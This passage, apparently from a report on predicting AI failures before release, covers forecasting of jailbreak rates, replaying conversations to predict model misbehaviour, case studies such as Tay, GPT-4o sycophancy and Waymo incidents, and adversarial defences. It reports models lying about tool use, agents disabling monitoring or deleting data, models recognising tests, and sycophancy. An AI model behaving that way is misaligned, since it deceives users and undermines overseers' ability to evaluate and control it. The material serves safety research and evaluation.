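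Böhme also forecast how much of the program's code the fuzzer would reach if it ran for longer. Eight of the eleven forecasts were within about one percentage point. But ten minutes into the run, when the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the code, the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7% and the true figure was 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to how the fuzzer adjusts its search based on what it has already found. People who look for jailbreaks and share their discoveries may progress just as unevenly.

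### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that records only success or failure misses how likely each outcome was. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model might refuse one request every time and another only 999 times in 1,000. A tester who tried each request once would probably see two refusals and think the requests equally safe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such differences in probability to forecast failures that a small test has not produced.

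The forecasts start with each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the probability that the model's response will show the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate p by repeating the query many times. If the behaviour is one particular response, the tester can instead calculate p directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word in that response.

These probabilities range from almost nothing to almost one, so Jones and colleagues convert each of them into a score:

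score = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a more dangerous query. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the worst flood in a century, identifies three possible shapes for the upper end of most distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called Gumbel, for which the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. If Q is the score that one query in n exceeds, then

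log(1/n) = aQ + b

where a and b are constants and a is negative, because high scores are rare. To find the constants, the tester fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 900 queries, the highest score stands for about one query in 900, the next for two in 900, and so on down to the tenth.

Extending the line then gives a forecast for a larger number of queries. Since log(1/n) is the same as −log n, the equation rearranges to

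Q = −(log n + b)/a

(Jones and colleagues mistakenly print this line with a minus sign before b.) The tester can turn Q back into a probability with p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

Suppose that the ten highest scores in a test of 900 queries lie exactly on a line. The tenth most dangerous query gets a harmful response one time in a million, and the most dangerous one time in a thousand. Then a is about −3.32 and b is about −13.22. For 90,000 queries, log n is 11.41, so Q is −0.55 and p is 0.18.

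| Rarity of the query | Score | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 90 | −2.63 | 0.000001 | Test |
| 1 in 900 | −1.93 | 0.001 | Test |
| 1 in 9,000 | −1.24 | 0.03 | Forecast |
| 1 in 90,000 | −0.55 | 0.18 | Forecast |

A developer whose worst test query caused a failure once in a thousand tries would forecast that, among 90,000 similar queries, one would cause that failure about 18% of the time.

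Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which its developers had trained to help without refusing, wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because this takes much less computation than generating and checking thousands of complete answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

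A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Across all the test sizes, 72% of forecasts fell within that margin, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method still did better than a simpler one based on the average query, whose average error was equivalent to a factor of about 250. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence, and the method produced them in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

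In a smaller, more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues generated complete answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and checked them for a keyword that would make the instructions useful. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the most dangerous query would succeed more than half the time.

Harm can also come from many queries that each rarely succeed. If 100,000 people each send a query with a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets one. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too. When they started from 1,000 queries, their average error was equivalent to a factor of about 20.

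None of these tests extended the line by more than three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect it to continue to billions of queries, but they lacked the resources to check. They also assume that queries in use come from the same source as those in the test, and that attackers do not adapt. An attacker who studies the model and rewrites failed prompts is not drawing queries at random, so the rarity of a dangerous prompt in the test is a poor guide to how soon that attacker will find one.

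### When the sample lacks a rare kind of input

A line fitted to the common queries can miss a rare kind. Suppose that in the example above, one query in 20,000 uses an obscure code that gets a harmful answer 90% of the time. The test of 900 queries has only about a 4% chance of including one, so the forecast for 90,000 queries would probably remain 18%. But 90,000 queries would almost certainly include at least one such query, and the true figure would be 90%.

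In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) distinguish ordinary noise from the error that arises when a test sample misses a kind of case. This second error, which they call the occupancy term, always makes the forecast too low. Noise tends to make a forecast based on the ten highest scores too high, but developers cannot rely on that overestimate as a margin of safety, because the missing kind of case may matter far more.

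Schwarzer and Niekum also tested forecasts on prompts that real people had written. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They then tried to forecast the highest score in a large set from a small one. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. An offensive first word is a minor failure, but the result is evidence that forecasts can be too low for real prompts as well as invented ones. Jones and colleagues had generated all their queries for a given substance from a single instruction, which may have left fewer rare kinds of query for a small sample to miss.

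Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a model's results on everyday prompts may reveal almost nothing about its results on unusual ones, in which case no formula can forecast the unusual results from the everyday ones. They propose fine-tuning the model instead, so that its worst scores fall close to the line. They tried this on a game in which a model must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimised against the model, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 for passwords not used in training, and made leaks far less likely.

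This kind of training can make forecasts more accurate without making the model safer. In an early version, the forecast improved while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to more than 50%, so the researchers restricted changes that make the model riskier.

Schwarzer and Niekum's approach suits a developer who already has examples of the rare kind of prompt. They trained it using sets of prompts as large as the simulated deployment and tested it only on kinds of prompt that had appeared in training. A developer with such examples could also add extra ones to the test and then adjust the estimate to account for them. Neither technique helps much with a jailbreak that nobody has thought of.

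### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make the sample itself more realistic. They take the conversations people had with one model and use them to forecast how the next will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026, describe five steps:

1. Choose recent conversations at random and cut each one off after a message from the user.
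2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Settle on a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of replies that fail as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations and compare the results.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They already had the outcomes for three of the releases, but they fixed their final forecasts for the other, GPT-5.4, after its release and before looking at its data.

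They compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, across nine kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and extremism. In the 13 cases where the true rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times (92%) and the existing tests 7 times (54%). This is a small sample, and three of the existing tests' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the tests could not show a change.

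Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. Many rates hardly change between one model and the next, so a forecast could often come close by repeating the old rate. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better.

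The simulation did beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases a developer cares about most. But a developer learns which rates have changed only after release, so it cannot choose to trust the simulation in just those cases.

The following selection includes some of the simulation's best and worst forecasts. All figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

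| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for the answer. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall sharply to 1.7 cases per 100,000, but it tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

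To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, since the model and the requests were the same. Most of the largest errors remained, which suggests they came from differences between the replay software and the live system. The researchers suspect one difference, which they have since corrected.

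The simulation has had one apparent success in finding a new kind of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated search on a simulation of that release and concluded that the search would have revealed the problem in advance. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, it was found in retrospect, and the behaviour was fairly common.

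OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a behaviour never appeared in 200,000 replayed messages, the rule of three would still allow a rate of about one in 67,000, or 15,000 cases per billion messages. The search for unknown kinds of misbehaviour is less sensitive. Williams and colleagues needed about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 to conclude that no new kind was occurring more often than about once in 35,000 replies. That conclusion assumed that their search would find any kind that appeared at least ten times.

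The sample has gaps in its coverage of misuse. It includes only people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and it excludes conversations with file attachments and all use through the programming interface that other companies' software connects to. It therefore misses a fraudster who opts out of data sharing or sends requests from a script. The graders also check the model's reply for disallowed content or dishonest behaviour, so they would have no reason to flag an ordinary email that the user later turns into phishing.

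OpenAI has since used the method for new releases. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of replies, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. To check the simulation, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5, and the results were off by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misbehaviour such as deception. But OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 before release, because it had since changed the simulation too much. The method's main advantage over other tests is that anyone can compare its forecasts with what happened, and this advantage disappears if the developer keeps changing how it measures.

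Replays are harder when the model is an agent that edits files and runs commands. A new model might act differently from the old one, and the developer cannot run an untested agent on live systems. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without permission, 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol.

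Astra may have behaved better partly because it recognised the test. Its written reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the several models that carried out the original tasks. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Expressed awareness of the test therefore doesn't explain the result, although a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

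### New tools and new users

All these methods assume that future use will resemble past use on a larger scale, but they can tolerate small differences. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, changes in what users asked for caused much less error than flaws in the replay software. Williams and colleagues calculate that with perfect replay software, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Older conversations gave less accurate forecasts, with an average error of a factor of 2.44 for WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 for recent ones.

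Giving a model a new tool is a bigger change. Suppose the translation company gives its model access to users' email accounts. None of its old conversations contains a request to send a message, because the app could not send one. Even if 30 million of those conversations were free of serious failures, the rule of three would put no limit on the rate of failures involving email. The number of uses that appeared only once in the old records can't be used to estimate how many uses the new tool has. The records also contain no near misses to extrapolate from, because the model could not have come close to sending a fraudulent email without access to an account. Williams and colleagues warn that their results should not be treated as evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do.

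A forecast can be wrong because a new model attracts different users, even if it refuses harmful requests as often as the old one. Suppose one user in 100,000 is a fraudster. A new model writes more convincing fake bank letters, which attracts more fraudsters, and the proportion rises to one in 1,000. If the new model refuses them just as often as the old one did, the number of fraudulent letters per 100,000 conversations still rises a hundredfold. Replaying the old conversations with the new model would not reveal this increase, because the new fraudsters are not in them.

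A developer also cannot rule this out by checking that the new users closely resemble the old ones. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, if the deployment is large enough, two sets of risk scores can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different extremes. For example, a hundred fraudsters among ten million customers would barely affect any average.

The obvious remedy is to collect a new sample, which a company can do by releasing a tool to a small group first and forecasting from how they use it. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing after the full release, by tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries and updating the forecast as they arrive. Both approaches replace some foresight with early detection, and the failures in the sample may harm real people. The first users may also not represent later ones, since a fraudster may not try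 the tool until someone else has shown that it is useful for fraud.

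## What developers expected and what happened after release

Forecasts from old conversations cannot cover new tools and users, so developers have to imagine what might go wrong with them. Some researchers have watched people try to do this, and a few records make it possible to compare what developers expected with what happened.

### How often developers look for trouble

*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities about the unintended consequences of their work. All 20 agreed that researchers should think about such consequences, and 18 had seen one of their own projects cause some. Yet none looked for possible consequences proactively. Ten said they spent too little time on this, and four said they spent none. They usually thought about consequences when something like a grant application or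 a conference's ethics statement required it.

Some developers relied on their university's ethics board, although American boards review the risks to study participants and may not consider effects on society. Others assumed that a project with good aims would do little harm, or that nobody would bother to misuse an academic prototype. One researcher put a language system online and expected few people to try it. It received more than a million inputs from people looking for faults, and the researcher spent nights repairing it.

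The interviewees were academics describing their own habits, and companies with legal departments may be more careful. The interviews also don't measure how well anyone would have predicted uses and misuses if they had tried. But they are a reason for caution about every later case in which a developer was surprised, because a surprise is evidence that nobody could have foreseen something only if somebody seriously tried to foresee it.

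### A tool for imagining harms

In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested whether software could help people make that attempt. Farsight works alongside the window where someone writes a prompt for an AI application. It finds news reports about past failures of similar applications, and it uses a language model to suggest possible uses, the people each use would affect and how it might harm them. For a program that detects toxic comments, Farsight sometimes suggested that a personnel department might use it to screen job applicants, a use few participants had expected.

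The trial involved 42 people at Google who write such prompts. The researchers randomly gave 14 Farsight, 14 a simpler version called Farsight Lite, and 14 a document that combined two existing guides on harms. Everyone first worked without help for up to ten minutes, listing possible harms from a program that shortens emails. They then used their assigned tool or document to list harms from the toxic-comment detector. Finally, they spent up to ten minutes listing harms from a program that summarises articles, again without help.

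People who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms in the last exercise than in the first. Users of Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more, and readers of the guides listed 0.14 fewer. At first, most people started from technical faults, such as a wrong summary. After using any of the three aids, more of them started from who would use the program and why. Both versions of Farsight prompted more thought about deliberate misuse than the guides did.

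A longer list of possible harms isn't necessarily a better forecast. Seven reviewers rated the likelihood and severity of each harm without knowing which tool its author had used, and the average ratings did not differ significantly between tools. The reviewers also barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A developer with thirty possible harms to consider and time to prevent five would get little help from such ratings. The programs were exercises, so nobody could check whether any of the harms occurred.

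Participants rated Farsight's news reports lower than its other features, partly because some reports had little to do with the program they were considering. *RiskLens* (2026) describes a successor that tries to find more relevant ones. It ranks past incidents by comparing them with the new product on explicit attributes, including technology, operation and users. Better matching could stop a developer from repeating another company's mistake, but no database will contain a new kind of failure before it first happens.

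### Forecasts from 2018

In February 2018, 26 researchers, with Miles Brundage as lead author, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They described how attackers might use AI within about five years to threaten digital, physical and political security.

The report predicted the kinds of harm well. One scenario involved realistic fake videos of state leaders making inflammatory remarks. In March 2022, somebody circulated a fake video in which Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. The report also predicted that AI would help fraudsters write messages tailored to each victim, and fraudsters now use chatbots for this.

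The report was less reliable about timing. It listed the automated discovery of software flaws, but in 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor still considered the added risk from open models low, and the hundreds of AI-assisted repairs to Firefox came in 2026. The report also described an assassin hiding a bomb in a cleaning robot that recognised a minister's face, but no such attack is widely known.

The report was also a poor guide to which uses would be common. Its scenarios for fake video were political, but 96% of the 14,678 fake videos that the Amsterdam company Deeptrace found online in 2019 were pornographic and made without the subject's consent.

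The 2018 scenarios came without probabilities, so nobody can score them as a set. A correct warning can also look like a false alarm if a company reads it and makes the attack impossible.

### What OpenAI prepared for

Brundage later joined OpenAI, where he and colleagues wrote *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). It compares what the company expected from GPT-3 with what it found after opening the model to outside developers in June 2020.

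OpenAI had studied influence operations, in which governments or others secretly try to sway public opinion, since before GPT-3 existed. It wrote its customer rules and built its misuse detection systems with expected risks in mind, such as misleading political content and malware. By March 2022, it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some were promoting dubious medical products through spam, and others were using it to act out racist fantasies.

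Neither spam nor racism was a new kind of harm. OpenAI admits that it didn't anticipate some of the misuse and underestimated how common other, anticipated forms would be, but it doesn't specify which were which. The difference matters to a company deciding where to put its staff, because a team can foresee a harm, rank it low, and have nobody working on it when it turns out to be the most frequent.

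OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once because it expected misuse to resemble earlier influence operations, in which people had written long misleading articles by hand. In a pilot study, such limits had little effect on violations of OpenAI's policies. The company came to believe short posts that make misleading content seem more popular could be the greater danger.

OpenAI also misjudged how GPT-3 would be deployed. It first regarded the model as an internal research project and removed toxic text from the training data less aggressively than it might have for a product.

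These records include only the misuse that OpenAI detected, and the company had designed its detection around the misuse it expected. A clumsy spammer is easier to notice than a skilled propagandist, so influence operations may have been more common than the records suggest. OpenAI also published no breakdown of the hundreds of cases. Its account is good evidence that unexpected forms of misuse occurred, but not of their share of the total.

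### Tay and the problem of hindsight

Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot for young American adults, on 23 March 2016. Within a day, users got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, who led Microsoft's research division, apologised two days after the release. He wrote that the company had tested Tay under many conditions and prepared for many types of abuse, but had overlooked the specific attack that a group of users carried out together. He did not describe the weakness. Journalists reported that Tay would repeat almost any sentence if a user first typed "repeat after me".

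Microsoft had therefore foreseen the kind of harm but not how it would come about. Its experience with XiaoIce may have misled it. Lee said some 40 million people were using that chatbot in China, but their many conversations took place in a different country and on different platforms, and they contained little warning of what a group of hostile Twitter users would do for fun.

Hindsight may make the mistake look more obvious than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, giving different people different endings. People who had read an ending rated it as more likely than people who had not, even when he asked them to answer as though they didn't know it. Similarly, anyone who reads about Tay today already knows which of many possible attacks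 succeeded. To judge Microsoft fairly, a reader would need a list of the abuses it had prepared for, which Lee's apology did not include.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Developers can also fail to foresee problems when nobody intends harm. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thai nurses photograph patients' eyes to find early signs. They used to send the photographs to a specialist and could wait up to ten weeks for an answer. Google developed a model that could give one in minutes. On stored photographs from Thailand, it caught 97% of the cases that needed a specialist, compared with 74% for human graders.

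*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede et al., 2020) describes what happened when 11 Thai clinics started to use Google's system for grading photographs of the retina. The system was designed to reject any photograph too poor to grade reliably, and in the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838, or 21%. A good photograph of the retina needs a dark room, and only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. The system referred patients with rejected photographs to a specialist, which could mean losing a day's work to travel to a hospital. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and on one screening day a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened from 200 to 100.

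Google's developers expected some poor photographs and designed the system to reject them rather than guess. They did not foresee how often conditions in the clinics' rooms would lead to rejections, or how a rejection would burden a patient who lived far from a hospital, and their tests on stored photographs could not reveal either problem.

In a later trial with 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) found that the model itself was right about 95% of the time, slightly more often than the retina specialists they compared it with. A developer can thus forecast a model's accuracy correctly and still be wrong about whether a clinic can use it. This surprise was avoidable because the clinics were known places where a visitor could have noticed the bright rooms in a morning, whereas Microsoft had no equivalent place to visit before it released Tay.

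### Flattery from GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised bad ideas and reinforced people's doubts and anger. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

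OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an additional training signal. It believed this had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

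OpenAI almost certainly knew that this kind of failure was possible, since its published rules already prohibited its models from being sycophantic. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic reported that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, so the literature had already described how training a model on users' approval could lead to sycophancy. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could stop a release. The trial with users made matters worse, because people who enjoy flattery will approve of a model that flatters them.

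OpenAI added that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Overpraising a birthday poem does little harm, but if a model praises someone's decision to stop taking medication, the person may become seriously ill. This change in use did not require a new feature. Users made it gradually, in conversations that passed through OpenAI's own computers, so the company could have noticed the trend without predicting it. Its later method of replaying recent conversations through a new model is one way to keep tests up to date with such changes.

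### Limiting where a car may drive

Developers of driverless cars can specify the conditions under which a vehicle may drive itself, instead of trying to foresee every setting. These conditions, called the operational design domain, can include the area, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. For example, a company that has not prepared its cars for snow can limit them to a city where snow is rare, such as Phoenix.

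Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has expanded where its cars drive in stages. According to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), its cars began to use freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. OpenAI had a similar purpose when it first limited GPT-3 to a small group of users and reviewed what customers planned to do with the model. A chatbot that now accepts any request from anyone has no comparable limits.

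Restricting a system to a domain means its developer only has to foresee the conditions inside it, but somebody or something must also recognise when those conditions end. This is easy if the boundary is a line on a map, but much harder if it can appear mid-journey, for example when a road floods. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the American road safety regulator, describes how a Waymo car on a faster road might detect an impassable flooded lane and slow down but not stop. While it worked on a permanent repair, Waymo tightened the weather limits on where its cars could operate.

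### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Some of Waymo's cars stopped and blocked the streets. The company had foreseen that traffic lights might fail. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars occasionally requested confirmation that their choice was safe. With so many signals dark at once, the requests arrived faster than Waymo could answer them.

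As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 remote staff can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. On an ordinary day, five requests arrive each minute and no car has to wait. During a power cut, 60 arrive each minute, so the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 20 minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another ten minutes for an answer, even though each car has behaved exactly as it did in tests.

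Waymo had thus foreseen that a single car might request confirmation, but not what would happen when hundreds did so at once. It had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The fleet then grew, which changed the deployment context even though the streets were the same.

A test of a single car would not have revealed two other features of that day. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also took out mobile networks, which can cut a car off from the people who help it remotely. A commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observes that some of the cars were blocking one another. Staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult for a company that handles each car separately.

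Stopping is usually the safe response when a driverless car leaves the conditions it was designed for or can't determine how to proceed, but during the power cut, stopping was the problem. Axios warned that after an earthquake or during a fire, hundreds of stationary cars could block emergency vehicles. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out.

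### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway incidents of 2026 are the clearest evidence that developers can foresee a problem and still fail to prevent it. The table draws on NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the Associated Press, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars respond to closures |
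| 18 May | Seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and resumed on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes | – |
| 9 November | Three more incidents | – |
| 11 November | California barred the cars from its freeways | Suspended freeway driving nationwide and filed a new recall |

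Waymo's first reported response to the autumn incidents was the nationwide suspension.

California's order also cited an incident on 6 November in which a Waymo car tried to get round police who were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Rivers reports that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder.

Waymo's filing gives two causes for the spring incidents. Sometimes the cars failed to recognise a construction zone. At other times they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, which could lead them into a construction zone. The new software recognised zones better, gave them more weight and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures.

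By July, a federal regulator had on record both the kind of harm and how it happened, and Waymo had equipped every affected car with a remedy. The cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes California's regulator as saying that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. Waymo knew what to prevent, but its remedy did not work for every arrangement of cones, signs and traffic.

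Something similar may have happened with school buses. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 because its cars sometimes stopped for a bus but drove off too early. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that regulators are investigating whether the update failed, and that most of the violations came after it.

The freeway incidents also show that an operational design domain is easier to enforce when the car doesn't have to recognise the conditions it excludes. Waymo can enforce a rule against freeways by planning routes that avoid them, but a rule against closed freeway lanes depends on the car detecting the closure. Waymo therefore fell back on the simpler rule, which prevents these incidents but also rules out every freeway journey that would have gone well.

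### A low crash rate despite the surprises

Tay, the clinics, GPT-4o and the closed lanes all attracted attention because something went wrong. They show that these types of failure happen, but not how often developers predict correctly, because few people write about an abuse that a developer foresaw and prevented, and nobody has counted the correct predictions. Companies also wrote several of these accounts, and a company that may face a lawsuit has a reason to describe its failure as hard to foresee.

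Crash records provide part of the missing comparison because they also cover uneventful miles. Waymo reports that its cars drove more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo puts the difference at 841 crashes, which implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026. The company also reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death.

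An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024, also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports average rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. However, Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) notes that Waymo's rate was higher than human drivers' in Austin, the fourth city.

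A company can therefore fail to foresee some situations, or fail to handle ones it has foreseen, and still cause much less harm on average than the drivers it replaces. Ordinary junctions and lane changes make up far more of the mileage than power cuts and closed ramps, so driving well in them can outweigh some failures in rare situations.

The crash rate leaves out some of those surprises altogether. A car that blocks a street in a power cut has not crashed. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents of the autumn, so they add nothing to the total either. Yet 11 is a small number. If each incident had the same independent chance p of injuring someone, the calculation behind the rule of three gives

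(1 − p)^11 = 0.05, so p ≈ 24%

Eleven incidents without an injury are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an injury risk of up to nearly one in four per incident. An earlier edition of Waymo's analysis took its human benchmarks from surface streets. If the current edition does the same, it provides little evidence of how the cars compare with human drivers on freeways.

The crash record is also weak evidence about misuse. Roadworkers aren't trying to make Waymo's software fail when they set out cones, so a situation that is rare this year will probably be rare next year. Tay's users, however, looked for a weakness that Microsoft had missed and exploited it repeatedly once they found it.

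## Adversarial testing of safeguards

Microsoft learned what Tay's users would try only after releasing the chatbot. A developer can learn some of this earlier by paying people to attack a system before strangers do. The developer sees not only successful attempts but also failed ones, which records of real abuse rarely include, and can watch what attackers do next when a safeguard stops them.

### Training image classifiers against one distortion

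The earliest evidence comes from image classifiers. Since about 2013, researchers have known that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake a school bus for an ostrich. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer generates altered images, labels them correctly and trains the classifier on them.

The developer has to decide which alterations to generate. If δ_i is the change to pixel i, two common limits are

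largest |δ_i| ≤ ε₁  and  sum of all |δ_i| ≤ ε₂

where ε₁ and ε₂ are thresholds that the developer chooses. The first limit permits a faint haze over the whole picture, and the second permits a few strong specks. A real attacker need not respect either, and might rotate the picture or add artificial snow.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tried 32 attacks of five types on classifiers that had each been trained against one type. Protection against one type did not always extend to the others, and sometimes it made a classifier easier to fool with them. The same group's *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, also from 2019, added attacks that imitate fog and snow, and existing defences gave little protection against these.

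Training against several types of attack at once was the obvious next step. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple statistical setting a classifier must give up some protection against one type to gain protection against another. When they trained a classifier of handwritten digits against three types together, it was right only about half the time under attack. It had learned to defeat the search method that produced its training examples, but its underlying weaknesses remained.

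Later researchers did better by describing the threat more generally. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi trained classifiers against any change that leaves a picture looking much the same to a person, as estimated by a model of human vision. Against an attacker who could choose among five types of attack not used in training, their classifier was more than twice as accurate as the next best. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues added eighteen new attacks to the fog-and-snow tests and found several techniques that helped against unforeseen attacks.

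A developer can get some protection against distortions it never imagined if it can specify what they have in common. This is harder with language, because an attacker must keep a picture recognisable to fool an image classifier, whereas a chatbot's user can rewrite a request completely. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve published defences for language models by adapting their attacks to each one, although most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

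### A filter trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports unusually detailed results for one of Anthropic's defences. The team began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what a chatbot may and may not discuss. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model wrote many requests and answers on each topic, and software translated them, paraphrased them and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. The team trained two filters on this text. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the chatbot writes it and stops the chatbot once the estimated chance of harm passes a threshold.

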